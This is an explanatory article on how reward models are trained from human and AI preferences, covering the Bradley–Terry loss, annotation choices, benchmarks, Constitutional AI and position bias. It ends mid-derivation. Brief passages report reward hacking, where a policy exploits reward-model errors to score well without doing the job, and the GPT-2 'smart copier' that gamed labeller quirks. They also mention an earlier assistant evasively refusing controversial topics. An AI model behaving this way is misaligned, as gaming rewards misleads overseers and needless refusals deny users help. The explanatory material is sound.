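# Reward models trained from human and AI preferences: how they learn, why they are hard to interpret, and how much data they need

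## What is a reward model, and why learn one from preferences?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to something an AI system has done, such as an answer to a question or a few seconds of play in a video game. A higher score means better behaviour. Developers usually train the reward model on records of which of two outputs a person or another AI model preferred, then use its scores to train the AI system. When people supply the preferences, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF became famous in late 2022 as part of the training of ChatGPT, and the developers of Claude, Llama and other leading language models have also used it.

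### Reinforcement learning in brief

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* illustrates it with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the room's temperature, and the *action* is switching the heater on or off. The *reward function* gives one point whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and nothing otherwise. The *policy* is the rule for choosing actions, such as turning the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states and actions in one run. At first the policy is close to random, and the temperature swings widely. Over many runs, the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that earned more points. The designer never specifies how to heat the room, so the reward function has to capture everything the designer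 wants.

A language model fits the same scheme with a few changes. The policy is the language model, the state is the user's prompt, and the action is the entire answer, which may run to hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words). The run ends there, because in the standard setting the answer does not determine the next prompt, and the reward is a single number for the complete answer. Training also starts from a model that already writes fluent text. In symbols, for prompts $x$ from a dataset $D$ and answers $y$ from the policy $\pi$, the aim is to find the policy that maximises

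$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,],$$

the average reward $r$ over prompts and answers. For the thermostat, a programmer can write $r$ in one line. For much of what people ask of a language model, nobody knows how to write it at all.

### Why choosing is easier than scoring

Summaries, for example, are easier to judge than to score with a formula. The OpenAI paper *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) compares models' summaries of Reddit posts. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for tips before his first date. He is nervous about cycling to the beach with a woman he met at a festival. A model trained only to imitate human-written summaries mentioned the date and the beach but left out that it was his first date. A model trained on human preferences included the first date, the cycling and his nerves, but left out how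 the two had met. Most readers could pick a favourite in seconds. A formula that made the same choices would have to weigh coverage against length, penalise an invented fact more than a clumsy word, and identify which details matter to someone who will never see the post.

Researchers already had a formula, ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. Stiennon and colleagues checked how often it favoured the same summary as the people they had hired to judge. On pairs from the imitation-trained models, it agreed with them about 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. On the better summaries from the preference-trained model, agreement fell to about 50%. ROUGE was also a poor target. When the researchers selected summaries for a high ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner, and at a much lower level, than when they selected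 for a high score from a learned reward model.

The main reason to ask people for comparisons is that they find them easier than marks out of ten, even though marks would make the formula unnecessary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried something like marks in early experiments and found that people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. Comparisons also avoid the problem that different people may use the same scale differently, and in the group's tests on synthetic tasks they were almost as useful as numbers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) also found that consistent comparisons were much easier to get from people than consistent scores. It separately tested which kind of label a neural network learns from better, using error-free computer-generated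 feedback. Comparisons worked clearly better on simulated robots, probably because the rewards varied so much in size that exact scores were hard to fit. On Atari video games, neither kind of label was consistently better.

People still disagree when they make comparisons. Even the researchers on the summary project, who had written the criteria, agreed with one another on only about 73% of pairs.

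Another reason to collect judgements is that people can often recognise good behaviour that they could not produce. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human's. A person cannot show it how to move, but can watch two short clips and say which looks more like a backflip.

Reinforcement learning may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying people to judge all of it would cost far too much. Instead, people judge a small sample, and a neural network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements and scores the rest. Christiano and colleagues estimated that this cut the human effort by roughly a factor of a thousand. The drawback is that the policy now trains against an approximation of what people prefer, including any errors in it.

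### The three stages of RLHF

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out what became the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to train a set of models called InstructGPT. First, in supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a range of prompts, and developers train an existing language model to imitate them. Second, the fine-tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, people rank them, and another network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answers higher scores. Its training assumes that the probability of a preference depends on the gap between the two answers' scores (the Bradley–Terry model). Third, in reinforcement learning, the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the language model towards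 higher scores. No person judges the answers at this stage. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the last two stages. According to Lambert, leading models by 2026 go through many such rounds of training.

### Where a reward can come from

Human comparisons are one of four sources of reward. A language model can also make the comparisons. Developers show it a prompt and two answers, ask which is better, and train a reward model on its choices. They can also skip the separate reward model and use the language model's scores directly as the reward. Both methods are called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), and a language model prompted to compare or score outputs is called an *LLM judge*.

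When a task has a checkable result, an ordinary program can supply the reward. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a script extracts the final answer, compares it with the known solution, and gives 1 for a match and 0 for a wrong or unreadable answer. For computer code, the program usually runs unit tests, which execute the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Researchers call training on such checks reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

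The remaining source is expert behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function from *demonstrations*, which are trajectories from someone who does the task well. The function it infers is one that would explain those trajectories. Some methods return it as readable code. Given a log of a well-run thermostat, such a method might output the rule about staying within two degrees of 70. The result looks much like an automatic check, but no programmer had to know the rule beforehand.

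### From simulated robots to chatbots

Researchers were learning rewards from people before language models made the idea famous. In TAMER, a 2009 system, people scored an agent's actions as it performed them, and a learned model of those scores was then used to train the policy. Other groups soon asked for preferences between whole trajectories, though on small problems. The closest earlier work that Christiano and colleagues name handled continuous tasks with only four degrees of freedom and assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

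Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, replaced the hand-coded features with deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained this way nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. The Atari results were less consistent. In Q*bert, the policy trained on human feedback never got past the first level, perhaps because such short clips of the game are confusing to judge. The most telling result was a backflip, which the team taught a simulated robot from 900 comparisons in under an hour, and for which it would be hard to write a reward function by hand. In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the policy first imitated expert play and then improved using a reward model trained on both preferences and demonstrations.

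Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to language in 2019, using a version of OpenAI's GPT-2. It worked well for continuing a story in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style. When trained to summarise, the policy became what they called a "smart copier", which copied whole sentences from the source and skipped the irrelevant opening. Labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy but none about copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. They preferred these summaries to ones written by people. That is weak evidence of quality, since some labellers may have been checking for copied text as a quick test of accuracy, and Ziegler and colleagues warned that training rewards a policy for exploiting quirks of the labelling process.

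The 2020 summary project by Stiennon and colleagues was partly a response to this. The researchers gave labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring whether the labellers agreed with them. People preferred the resulting model's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for an imitation-trained model ten times its size. The preference-trained models wrote longer summaries, which explained some of the advantage, but most of it remained after correcting for length.

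InstructGPT extended the method from one task to many kinds of instructions. People preferred answers from its smallest version, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those of the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. These judges came from the same pool of labellers whose preferences had shaped the training, but labellers who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. Ouyang and colleagues had fitted the model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their 40 contractors and themselves, and made no claim about human values at large. ChatGPT followed within the year and used the same methods with small changes to the data collection. At about the same time, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began to replace some human labels with a language model's judgements against a list of written principles, a method it named Constitutional AI.

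### Where learned rewards are still in use

As of 2026, RLHF is one part of *post-training*, which covers everything developers do to a language model after it has learned to predict text. In Lambert's rough division, supervised fine-tuning teaches the question-and-answer format, preference training shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and verifiable rewards raise performance in areas such as mathematics and code. He writes that most new ideas now concern verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, was trained with both kinds of reward. A long stage of reinforcement learning used problems with checkable answers. A later stage mixed such problems with general requests, and reward models trained on preferences scored the responses to the general requests.

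Programmatic checks have replaced learned reward models wherever possible. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to post-training, points out that a program returns the same score every time and takes almost no compute, while a learned reward model is a second network to run and only approximates what the developer wants. Training can lead a policy to exploit the model's errors, so that it scores well without doing the job, a failure known as *reward hacking*. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) adds that reward models which output a single score have done little to improve performance on hard reasoning problems. It also notes that verifiable rewards suit mathematics and code with easily checked answers, but don't extend to tasks where checking is hard. *What Broke & Why* recommends making a task checkable if at all possible, and accepting the drawbacks of a learned model for things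 like open-ended helpfulness. Even a perfect check is not always enough because, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) observes, a developer may care about an answer's style or length as well as its correctness, and still has to decide how much each should count.

Current recipes support that advice. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe, includes an RLHF stage in which a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, scores the policy's answers. As *DCRL* (2026) describes, that model learned from preference data that people and AI systems curated together. *Rufus-Air* took its prompts from an older collection of human comparisons but did not use the preference labels in training. A developer can therefore now run RLHF without collecting any new human judgements. However, training on the unfiltered prompts made the policy noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding.

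On open-ended tasks, *rubrics* are also an alternative to preference-trained reward models. A rubric is a written list of criteria that an LLM judge applies to an answer. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), a small commercial model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judges each criterion separately. The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets, minus deductions for specified faults, with a minimum of zero. This method doesn't require training a reward model, but the quality of the reward depends on how accurately the judge applies the criteria.

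Developers therefore still use preference-trained reward models for tasks where no program can check whether an answer is right. Mistaken scores are also hard to notice on these tasks, so it matters how developers train such a model from comparisons and why people find it so hard to tell what a trained one rewards. The amount of data needed also matters, especially if other methods can recover a reward that people can read from a handful of demonstrations.

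## How is a reward model trained from human comparisons?

The core of a reward model's training code is three lines of Python in Lambert's textbook. Developers make most of the decisions that shape the model's scores before training, when they choose what people will compare and tell them what counts as better.

### Collecting the comparisons

Training a reward model starts with collecting prompts. For InstructGPT's reward model, customers typed about four in five of the training prompts into a test page for earlier versions of InstructGPT, and contractors wrote the rest. Ouyang and colleagues removed near-duplicates and personal information, and accepted at most 200 prompts from any one customer. Nearly half of the prompts asked the model to write something, such as a short story, and over 96% of the data was in English.

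Gaps in the training prompts can cause errors in the finished system. When the researchers asked InstructGPT why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspected that too few training prompts had contained a false premise.

Developers also set some prompts aside for testing. Ouyang and colleagues split the data by customer, so no customer's requests appeared in both the training and test sets. One customer's requests may closely resemble one another, so a model could otherwise do well on the test just by having seen similar ones in training.

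For each prompt, InstructGPT's annotators compared between four and nine answers. Most came from versions of the model trained only to imitate human-written answers, and some came from versions that had already been trained with reinforcement learning. The choice of answers affects how hard the comparison is. In the summary project, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers had the most difficulty comparing two highly random samples from the same reinforcement-trained model.

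InstructGPT's annotators had to pass a screening test. Candidates flagged sensitive text, ranked answers, wrote replies to delicate prompts, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own and looked for about 75% agreement, though this was not a strict cut-off. As a result, the preferences came from people who already tended to agree with the researchers.

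Annotators also need to know what to do when criteria conflict. When labelling the training data, InstructGPT's annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The researchers reversed this priority for the final evaluation because they cared most about truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model was trained on a different standard from the one used to evaluate the finished system. For borderline cases, the evaluation instructions suggested that annotators consider which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

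Even a small instruction to annotators can change how the trained system behaves. Ouyang and colleagues told InstructGPT's annotators to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked about firing a cannonball directly at a pumpkin, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result, then listed some possibilities. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the annotators favoured hedged answers and that the reward model learned this preference.

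Annotators can record more than which answer they prefer. InstructGPT's annotators also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts, although the reward model learned only from the rankings. In HelpSteer3, a public dataset, each pair has a score from −3 to 3 that shows which answer is better and by how much. According to Lambert, the most common practice is to discard the strength of the preference and keep only which answer was chosen and which was rejected.

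Developers treat ties in different ways. *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI system that answers questions by browsing the web, kept ties and counted each one as half a vote for each answer. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) removed the ties from HelpSteer3 before training.

Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful for training their reward model than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than discarding them. Dropping the workers who most often disagreed with the researchers did not help either.

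### Turning a language model into a reward model

A reward model is a language model with a different final layer. An ordinary language model reads text from left to right and computes a long list of numbers, the *hidden state*, at each token. Its final layer converts that list into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores determine what comes next. To make a reward model, developers remove this layer and attach one that converts the hidden state into a single number:

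$$r_\theta(x,y) = w\cdot h_{\text{last}} + b.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer and $h_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state at the answer's last token. The new layer has a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and $\theta$ stands for all the network's adjustable numbers. Developers take the score at the last token because that is the only position where the network has processed the entire prompt and answer.

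InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, although the largest policy had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and the smaller one needed far less compute.

Some reward models produce several scores over the course of an answer. An *outcome reward model* estimates at every token whether the answer will turn out to be correct, and a *process reward model* scores each step of a chain of reasoning. Both usually learn from correctness labels instead of preferences.

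### The Bradley–Terry loss

Annotators choose between answers but never write down a reward, so training needs a rule that connects choices to scores. The usual rule comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength $p$, and assumes that the probability of someone choosing A over B is A's share of their combined strength, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. If each strength is written as $e^{r}$, where the reward $r$ can be any number, this becomes

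$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}} = \sigma\big(r(A)-r(B)\big).$$

The second step divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(A)}$. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. When the two rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5.

Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible. The *loss* for one comparison, which training tries to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the observed choice:

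$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Suppose $r(A)=1.2$ and $r(B)=0.4$. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives A a probability of $1/(1+e^{-0.8}) = 0.690$ of being chosen. If the annotator chose A, the loss is $-\log 0.690 = 0.371$. If the annotator chose B, it is $-\log 0.310 = 1.171$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has a magnitude of one minus the probability of the observed choice. This is 0.310 for A and 0.690 for B, so an unexpected choice changes the network more than an expected one.

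The logarithm matters because people disagree. If 69% of annotators would choose A, the average loss is lowest, at about 0.62, when the gap is 0.8. A gap of 3 would be overconfident and raise the average loss to 0.98. Lambert points out that maximising the average probability is a different objective from maximising the average of its logarithm. In this example, maximising the average probability would favour an ever larger gap, pushing the predicted probability of A towards 100% even though only 69% of annotators would choose it.

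*WebGPT* uses the same formula for ties but labels them as 50% preference for each answer, so the loss is the average of the losses for the two possible choices. That average is lowest, at 0.693, when the rewards are equal, so a tie trains the network to give both answers the same score. Developers who discard ties lose this information.

Adding 5, or any other constant, to both rewards leaves the probability and both losses unchanged, because the gap between the rewards (now 6.2 and 5.4) is still 0.8. Since annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, the constant could differ from one prompt to the next without affecting the loss. If a poem scores 3 and a recipe written for another prompt scores 1, the training data doesn't establish that the poem is the better answer. Ouyang and colleagues shifted all their scores by one constant so that the human-written answers averaged zero,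 but this did not make scores comparable between prompts.

### Preferences that Bradley–Terry cannot capture

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one score per answer can explain every choice, which forces preferences to be consistent. If people choose A over B 70% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, the two score gaps add up, so the model must predict that people will choose A over C about 84% of the time.

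Preferences can also be *intransitive*, meaning they run in a circle. Suppose one annotator ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, even though each person is consistent. No set of scores can reproduce this pattern. The best fit gives all three answers the same reward and predicts an even split on every pair, when the actual split is 67 to 33. A network that takes both answers as input and predicts the choice directly can represent the circle, but it does not give each answer its own score, which the standard reinforcement learning stage needs.

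Disagreement can cause problems even when preferences don't form a circle. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Mansoor, 2023) shows one pair of summaries that split annotators 11 to 11 and another on which they all agreed. If the data contained every vote, training would push the rewards for the first pair together and those for the second pair far apart. If it contained only one vote per pair, each pair would just have one chosen and one rejected summary, and the network could learn the difference only from votes on other, similar pairs.

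A single label also leaves out how strongly the annotator felt. Someone who finds A slightly better and someone who finds it far better produce the same record. Meta's developers tried to correct this in Llama 2 by subtracting a *margin* $m$ from the gap:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})-m\big).$$

In Lambert's example, an annotator rates the chosen answer 5 and the rejected answer 2, so the margin is 3. With the earlier gap of 0.8, this margin raises the loss from 0.371 to 2.305. Training then pushes strongly to widen the gap until it passes 3. Meta removed the margin in Llama 3 because it improved results less at larger scale.

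Margins based on ratings also bring back the inconsistent use of scales that comparisons were meant to avoid. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rating with another comparison. An annotator decides which of two pairs, possibly from different prompts, shows the stronger preference. The reward gap in the weaker pair becomes the margin for the stronger one. The method treats this margin as fixed during each update, because otherwise the network could reduce its loss by reversing the weaker preference.

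Chittepu and colleagues tested this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. On held-out pairs, their most accurate version beat the nearest alternative by about 8 percentage points. It also beat a version that had access to the true margins, which in this test were differences between scores that language models had assigned. The gain may therefore be smaller with human annotators. It also may not carry over to separate reward models.

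The improvement also came from pairs with a weak preference, while the model did somewhat worse on pairs with a strong one. Chittepu and colleagues warn that this tradeoff can make the policy's writing worse. Another version, trained more often on strong preferences, was less accurate on the held-out pairs but better estimated how strong each preference was.

### Ranking several answers at once

Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators to rank several answers at once to collect comparisons faster. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. A ranking cannot contain circular preferences, even if the annotator might have shown them when comparing the pairs separately.

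Each answer appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so the pairs are not independent judgements. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model *overfitted* in a single pass, meaning it fitted the training pairs at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Using the same answer in eight separate updates had much the same effect as going through the data several times.

They solved this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same *batch*, the group of examples behind a single update, and averaging their losses:

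$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

The average prevents a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. The network also does less computation, because it processes each of the nine answers once and reuses the score in all eight pairs that include that answer. The reward model stopped overfitting and was much more accurate on held-out comparisons.

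The Plackett–Luce model treats the whole ranking at once, as a series of choices in which the annotator picks the best of all $K$ answers, then the best of those left, and so on. The probability of each pick is $e^{r}$ for the chosen answer divided by the sum of $e^{r}$ over all the answers still available. Multiplying these probabilities gives the probability of the ranking, and with only two answers the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry. The developers of Starling, an early open model, trained its reward model this way. Ziegler and colleagues collected labels that correspond to the first pick alone, by having annotators select the best of several summaries.

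Even with the pairs grouped by prompt, most developers stop after one pass through the data, or one *epoch*, to avoid overfitting. The loss never reaches zero, so further passes keep widening the score gap on pairs that the network already ranks correctly. Some labels are mistakes or unusual opinions, and to fit those the network has to memorise something about the particular text, which a model with billions of parameters can easily do. Developers sometimes train for more epochs when they have little data. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023), which had only 2,835 training examples, trained its preference-based reward model for 30 epochs.

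### A recent recipe: Nemotron-Cascade

Wang and colleagues trained a reward model for Nemotron-Cascade, a family of reasoning models that Nvidia released in December 2025. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion parameters that could already follow instructions, and added a linear layer that outputs the score.

The training data contained 82,000 preference pairs, of which about 46,000 came from the public datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The team generated further pairs with language models. One model rewrote a prompt to be slightly off topic, and a strong model answered the rewritten version. The team used that answer as the rejected one for the original prompt, and a weaker model's answer to the original prompt as the chosen one. The rejected answer might be well written but was off topic, so the reward model could not tell the two apart by writing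 quality alone. The team also asked strong models for subtly wrong answers, but this did not work.

Training used the Bradley–Terry loss with a batch size of 256 and the AdamW optimiser, a standard algorithm for updating a network's weights. The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, was $2\times10^{-6}$. Training lasted one epoch, or roughly 320 updates, which gave better results than longer runs.

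Wang and colleagues also compared starting models on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model scores the better answer higher.

| Starting model | RewardBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 91.98 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 93.22 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 93.56 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 95.15 |
| WorldPM-72B | 94.08 |
| Qwen3-14B, thinking mode off | 91.72 |
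| Qwen3-14B, thinking mode on | 46.38 |

Larger models did better, while smaller ones tended to score an answer's style more than its overall quality. WorldPM, a version of Qwen2.5-72B with extra training on about 15 million preferences, was ahead early in training but finished slightly behind. The newer Qwen3 reasoning model was a poor starting point, and it did no better than chance with its thinking mode on. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because its developers optimised it mainly for tasks like mathematics and code.

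### Testing the result

The simplest test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out comparisons, meaning how often it gives the higher score to the answer an annotator chose. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of annotators in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of annotators in the left-out group 69.6% of the time. This small drop suggests that the models learned mostly preferences that the annotators shared.

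InstructGPT's reward model predicted annotators' choices with 72.4% accuracy, close to the 72.6% rate at which annotators agreed with one another. However, a model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which annotators agree. Two annotators disagree whenever exactly one of them departs from the majority view, while a model that always sides with the majority is wrong only when the annotator it is predicting departs from it. If every pair of responses split people 84 to 16, annotators would agree about 73% of the time, and an ideal model would be right 84% of the time. If people were instead unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, with the same overall agreement rate, an ideal model would be right only about 73% of the time. The real limit probably lies somewhere between, so InstructGPT's reward model may have been close to that limit or well below it.

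Agreement also depends on who the labellers are and which pairs they compare. Stiennon and colleagues found rates ranging from about 65%, for the least proficient labellers on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group of annotators without a screening test, and these annotators agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. A reward model's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the agreement rate for the same comparisons.

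Researchers compare reward models from different developers on shared benchmarks. The first, RewardBench, covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Others now test particular weaknesses, such as sensitivity to typing errors, or particular uses, such as judging images. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a harder successor. Eight reward models that scored between 76% and 86% on RewardBench scored between 55% and 69% on the new version.

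A high score is useful to a developer only if it leads to a better policy. Researchers can check this without further training by using *best-of-N sampling*, in which they sample N answers from the policy and keep the one the reward model scores highest. They can also train a policy against the reward model with PPO and test that policy.

For the same eight reward models, benchmark scores barely predicted the results of PPO. The *RewardBench 2* scores differed by up to 13 points, but the trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7 on the tests used to compare them. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best policy. However, all eight were strong models, and *RewardBench 2* classes them all as "on-policy", meaning matched to the policy they trained. *RewardBench 2* found that this match matters in addition to the score.

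Similarly, Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low scores on the original RewardBench usually produced poorly aligned policies, but the highest-scoring model did not always produce the best policy. They attribute this partly to the benchmark and partly to random variation in reinforcement learning. The evidence suggests that these benchmarks are useful for ruling out bad reward models but much less useful for choosing among good ones.

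Newer benchmarks have improved on this only a little. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests how well reward models reflect individual users' preferences, measures the Spearman correlation between its ranking of reward models and the ranking of the policies they produce. This correlation is 1 when the two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. For policies trained with PPO, it was 0.37, compared with 0.03 and 0.14 for two other personalised benchmarks. For best-of-N sampling, it was 0.26, compared with 0.09 for both others.

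The link may be weak partly because a reward model can choose the right answer for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write a rationale before giving a verdict. The accuracy of their verdicts poorly predicted how well the resulting policies performed. A measure that also considered whether the rationale was sound predicted performance far better, with a correlation of 0.947 on HelpSteer3. A standard reward model outputs only a number, so it has no rationale to check.

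## How does feedback from an AI model replace human labels?

The Bradley–Terry loss works the same way whether a person or a language model picked the better answer, so an LLM judge can label the pairs for a reward model. It can also label some of the pairs while people label the rest, or score answers directly during reinforcement learning.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but used a language model to supply all the labels for harmlessness. The company's previous assistant had learned from human judgements of both, and it often refused to discuss controversial subjects because crowdworkers had favoured evasive answers to harmful requests. The new method was also meant to make the aims of training open to inspection. The model's choices were guided by 16 written principles that anyone can read, whereas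 nobody can work out what tens of thousands of human labels reward in total. One principle is to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

The researchers first used the principles to prepare the policy. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, an assistant trained only for helpfulness recommended an app. The researchers prompted it to criticise and rewrite this answer using one of the principles, and it then called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They repeated this for many harmful requests, drawing a principle at random each time, and trained a model to imitate the rewritten answers.

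That model then wrote two answers to each of 182,831 prompts designed to draw out harmful replies. A separate language model, the judge, received the conversation, a randomly chosen principle and the two answers, marked (A) and (B), as a multiple-choice question. The researchers took the probabilities the judge gave to the two options as its next token and rescaled them to add up to one. If the judge gave (A) a probability of 0.32 and (B) 0.08, the label would be 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B. This is called a *soft label*, as opposed to a *hard label*, which would record only that A won.

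The reward model learned from these labels and 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, probably because the judge's probabilities were fairly well *calibrated*, meaning that when it gave an option 80%, that option was right about 80% of the time. Asking large models to reason step by step made them more accurate judges but made their probabilities less well calibrated, because the reasoning usually named a winner and so pushed the probability close to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues got the best results by limiting the labels from step-by-step reasoning to between 40% and 60%, so a probability of 100% for A became a label of 60%. Without the limit, the policy learned to give more extreme responses.

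Crowdworkers found the resulting policies less harmful than policies trained on human harm labels, equally helpful, and almost never evasive. The test somewhat favoured the new policies, because the researchers had told these crowdworkers to prefer thoughtful refusals to evasive ones, whereas the human harm labels were collected before that instruction. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better standard rather than a better labeller. With AI labels, though, developers can change the standard by rewriting the principles and rerunning the judge.

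### Testing AI labels against human labels

Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). They took existing datasets of human comparisons and had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs. They trained one reward model on the human labels and another on the AI labels, then used each to train a policy that started from PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller version. The baseline was a policy trained without reinforcement learning.

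The table shows how often people preferred the first policy in each row. A second figure in brackets is an estimate for answers of equal length.

| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels vs baseline | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
| Human labels vs baseline | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI labels vs human labels | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |
| Small judge's labels vs baseline | 68% (59%) | – |
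| Small judge's direct scores vs baseline | 74% (65%) | 66% |
| Small judge's direct scores vs its labels | 60% (56%) | – |

AI and human labels produced equally good policies on both tasks, within the margin of error. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, people rated 88% of answers harmless from the policy trained on AI labels, compared with 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline. Correcting for length matters most for the summaries, where both trained policies wrote more than the baseline. The correction reduced how often people preferred the AI-trained policy's summaries to the baseline's from 71% to 59%.

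The small judge in the last three rows is PaLM 2 XS, the same size as the policy. To score answers directly, it rates each one from 1 to 10. The researchers multiplied each possible score by the probability the judge gave it and added the results, so a judge split evenly between 7 and 8 produces 7.5. They rescaled this number to lie between −1 and 1 and used it as the reward.

Lee and colleagues suggest two reasons why training a policy on a judge's direct scores works better than using a reward model trained on the same judge's labels. The reward model copies the judge imperfectly, and it goes out of date because it learned from the original policy's answers but has to score a policy that keeps changing. The disadvantage of direct scoring is that the judge has to run on every answer during training. A judge that only labels pairs runs before the policy is trained, so developers can use a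 bigger one.

Mixing human and AI labels for the summaries did not help. The policy trained on both beat the baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for the policy trained on human labels alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues say other mixtures might work better, such as a few human labels with many more AI labels.

### Why the judge sees each pair twice

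A judge's choice can depend on which answer comes first, a tendency called *position bias*. Lee and colleagues showed their judges each pair of summaries in both orders and counted how often a judge picked the same position both times, and so chose a different summary each time. This happened on 18% of pairs for PaLM 2 L, 21% for a middle-sized version and 56% for PaLM 2 XS. In those cases, the large judge nearly always chose the first summary and the two smaller judges nearly always chose the second, so developers can't correct for the bias by assuming that it favors the same position in every model.

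The researchers' remedy was to average the two results. Suppose the judge gives answer A a probability of 0.80 when A comes first and 0.60 when B comes first. The answers are the same, so the order must account for the difference. The averaged label for A is

$$\frac{0.80+0.60}{2}=0.70.$$

Suppose the AI model adds 0.10 to the probability of whichever answer comes first. This raises A's probability in one order and lowers it by the same amount in the other, so averaging the two removes the bias. If A wins in both orders, the bias would not show up in hard labels. If the preferred answer changes with the order, for example because A's probability drops from 0.80 to 0.30, the average is 0.55 and the pair is treated as close to a tie.

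The reward model then learns from the 0.70 directly. If $g$ is the gap between the two rewards, the loss is

$$-0.70\log\sigma(g)-0.30\log\sigma(-g),$$

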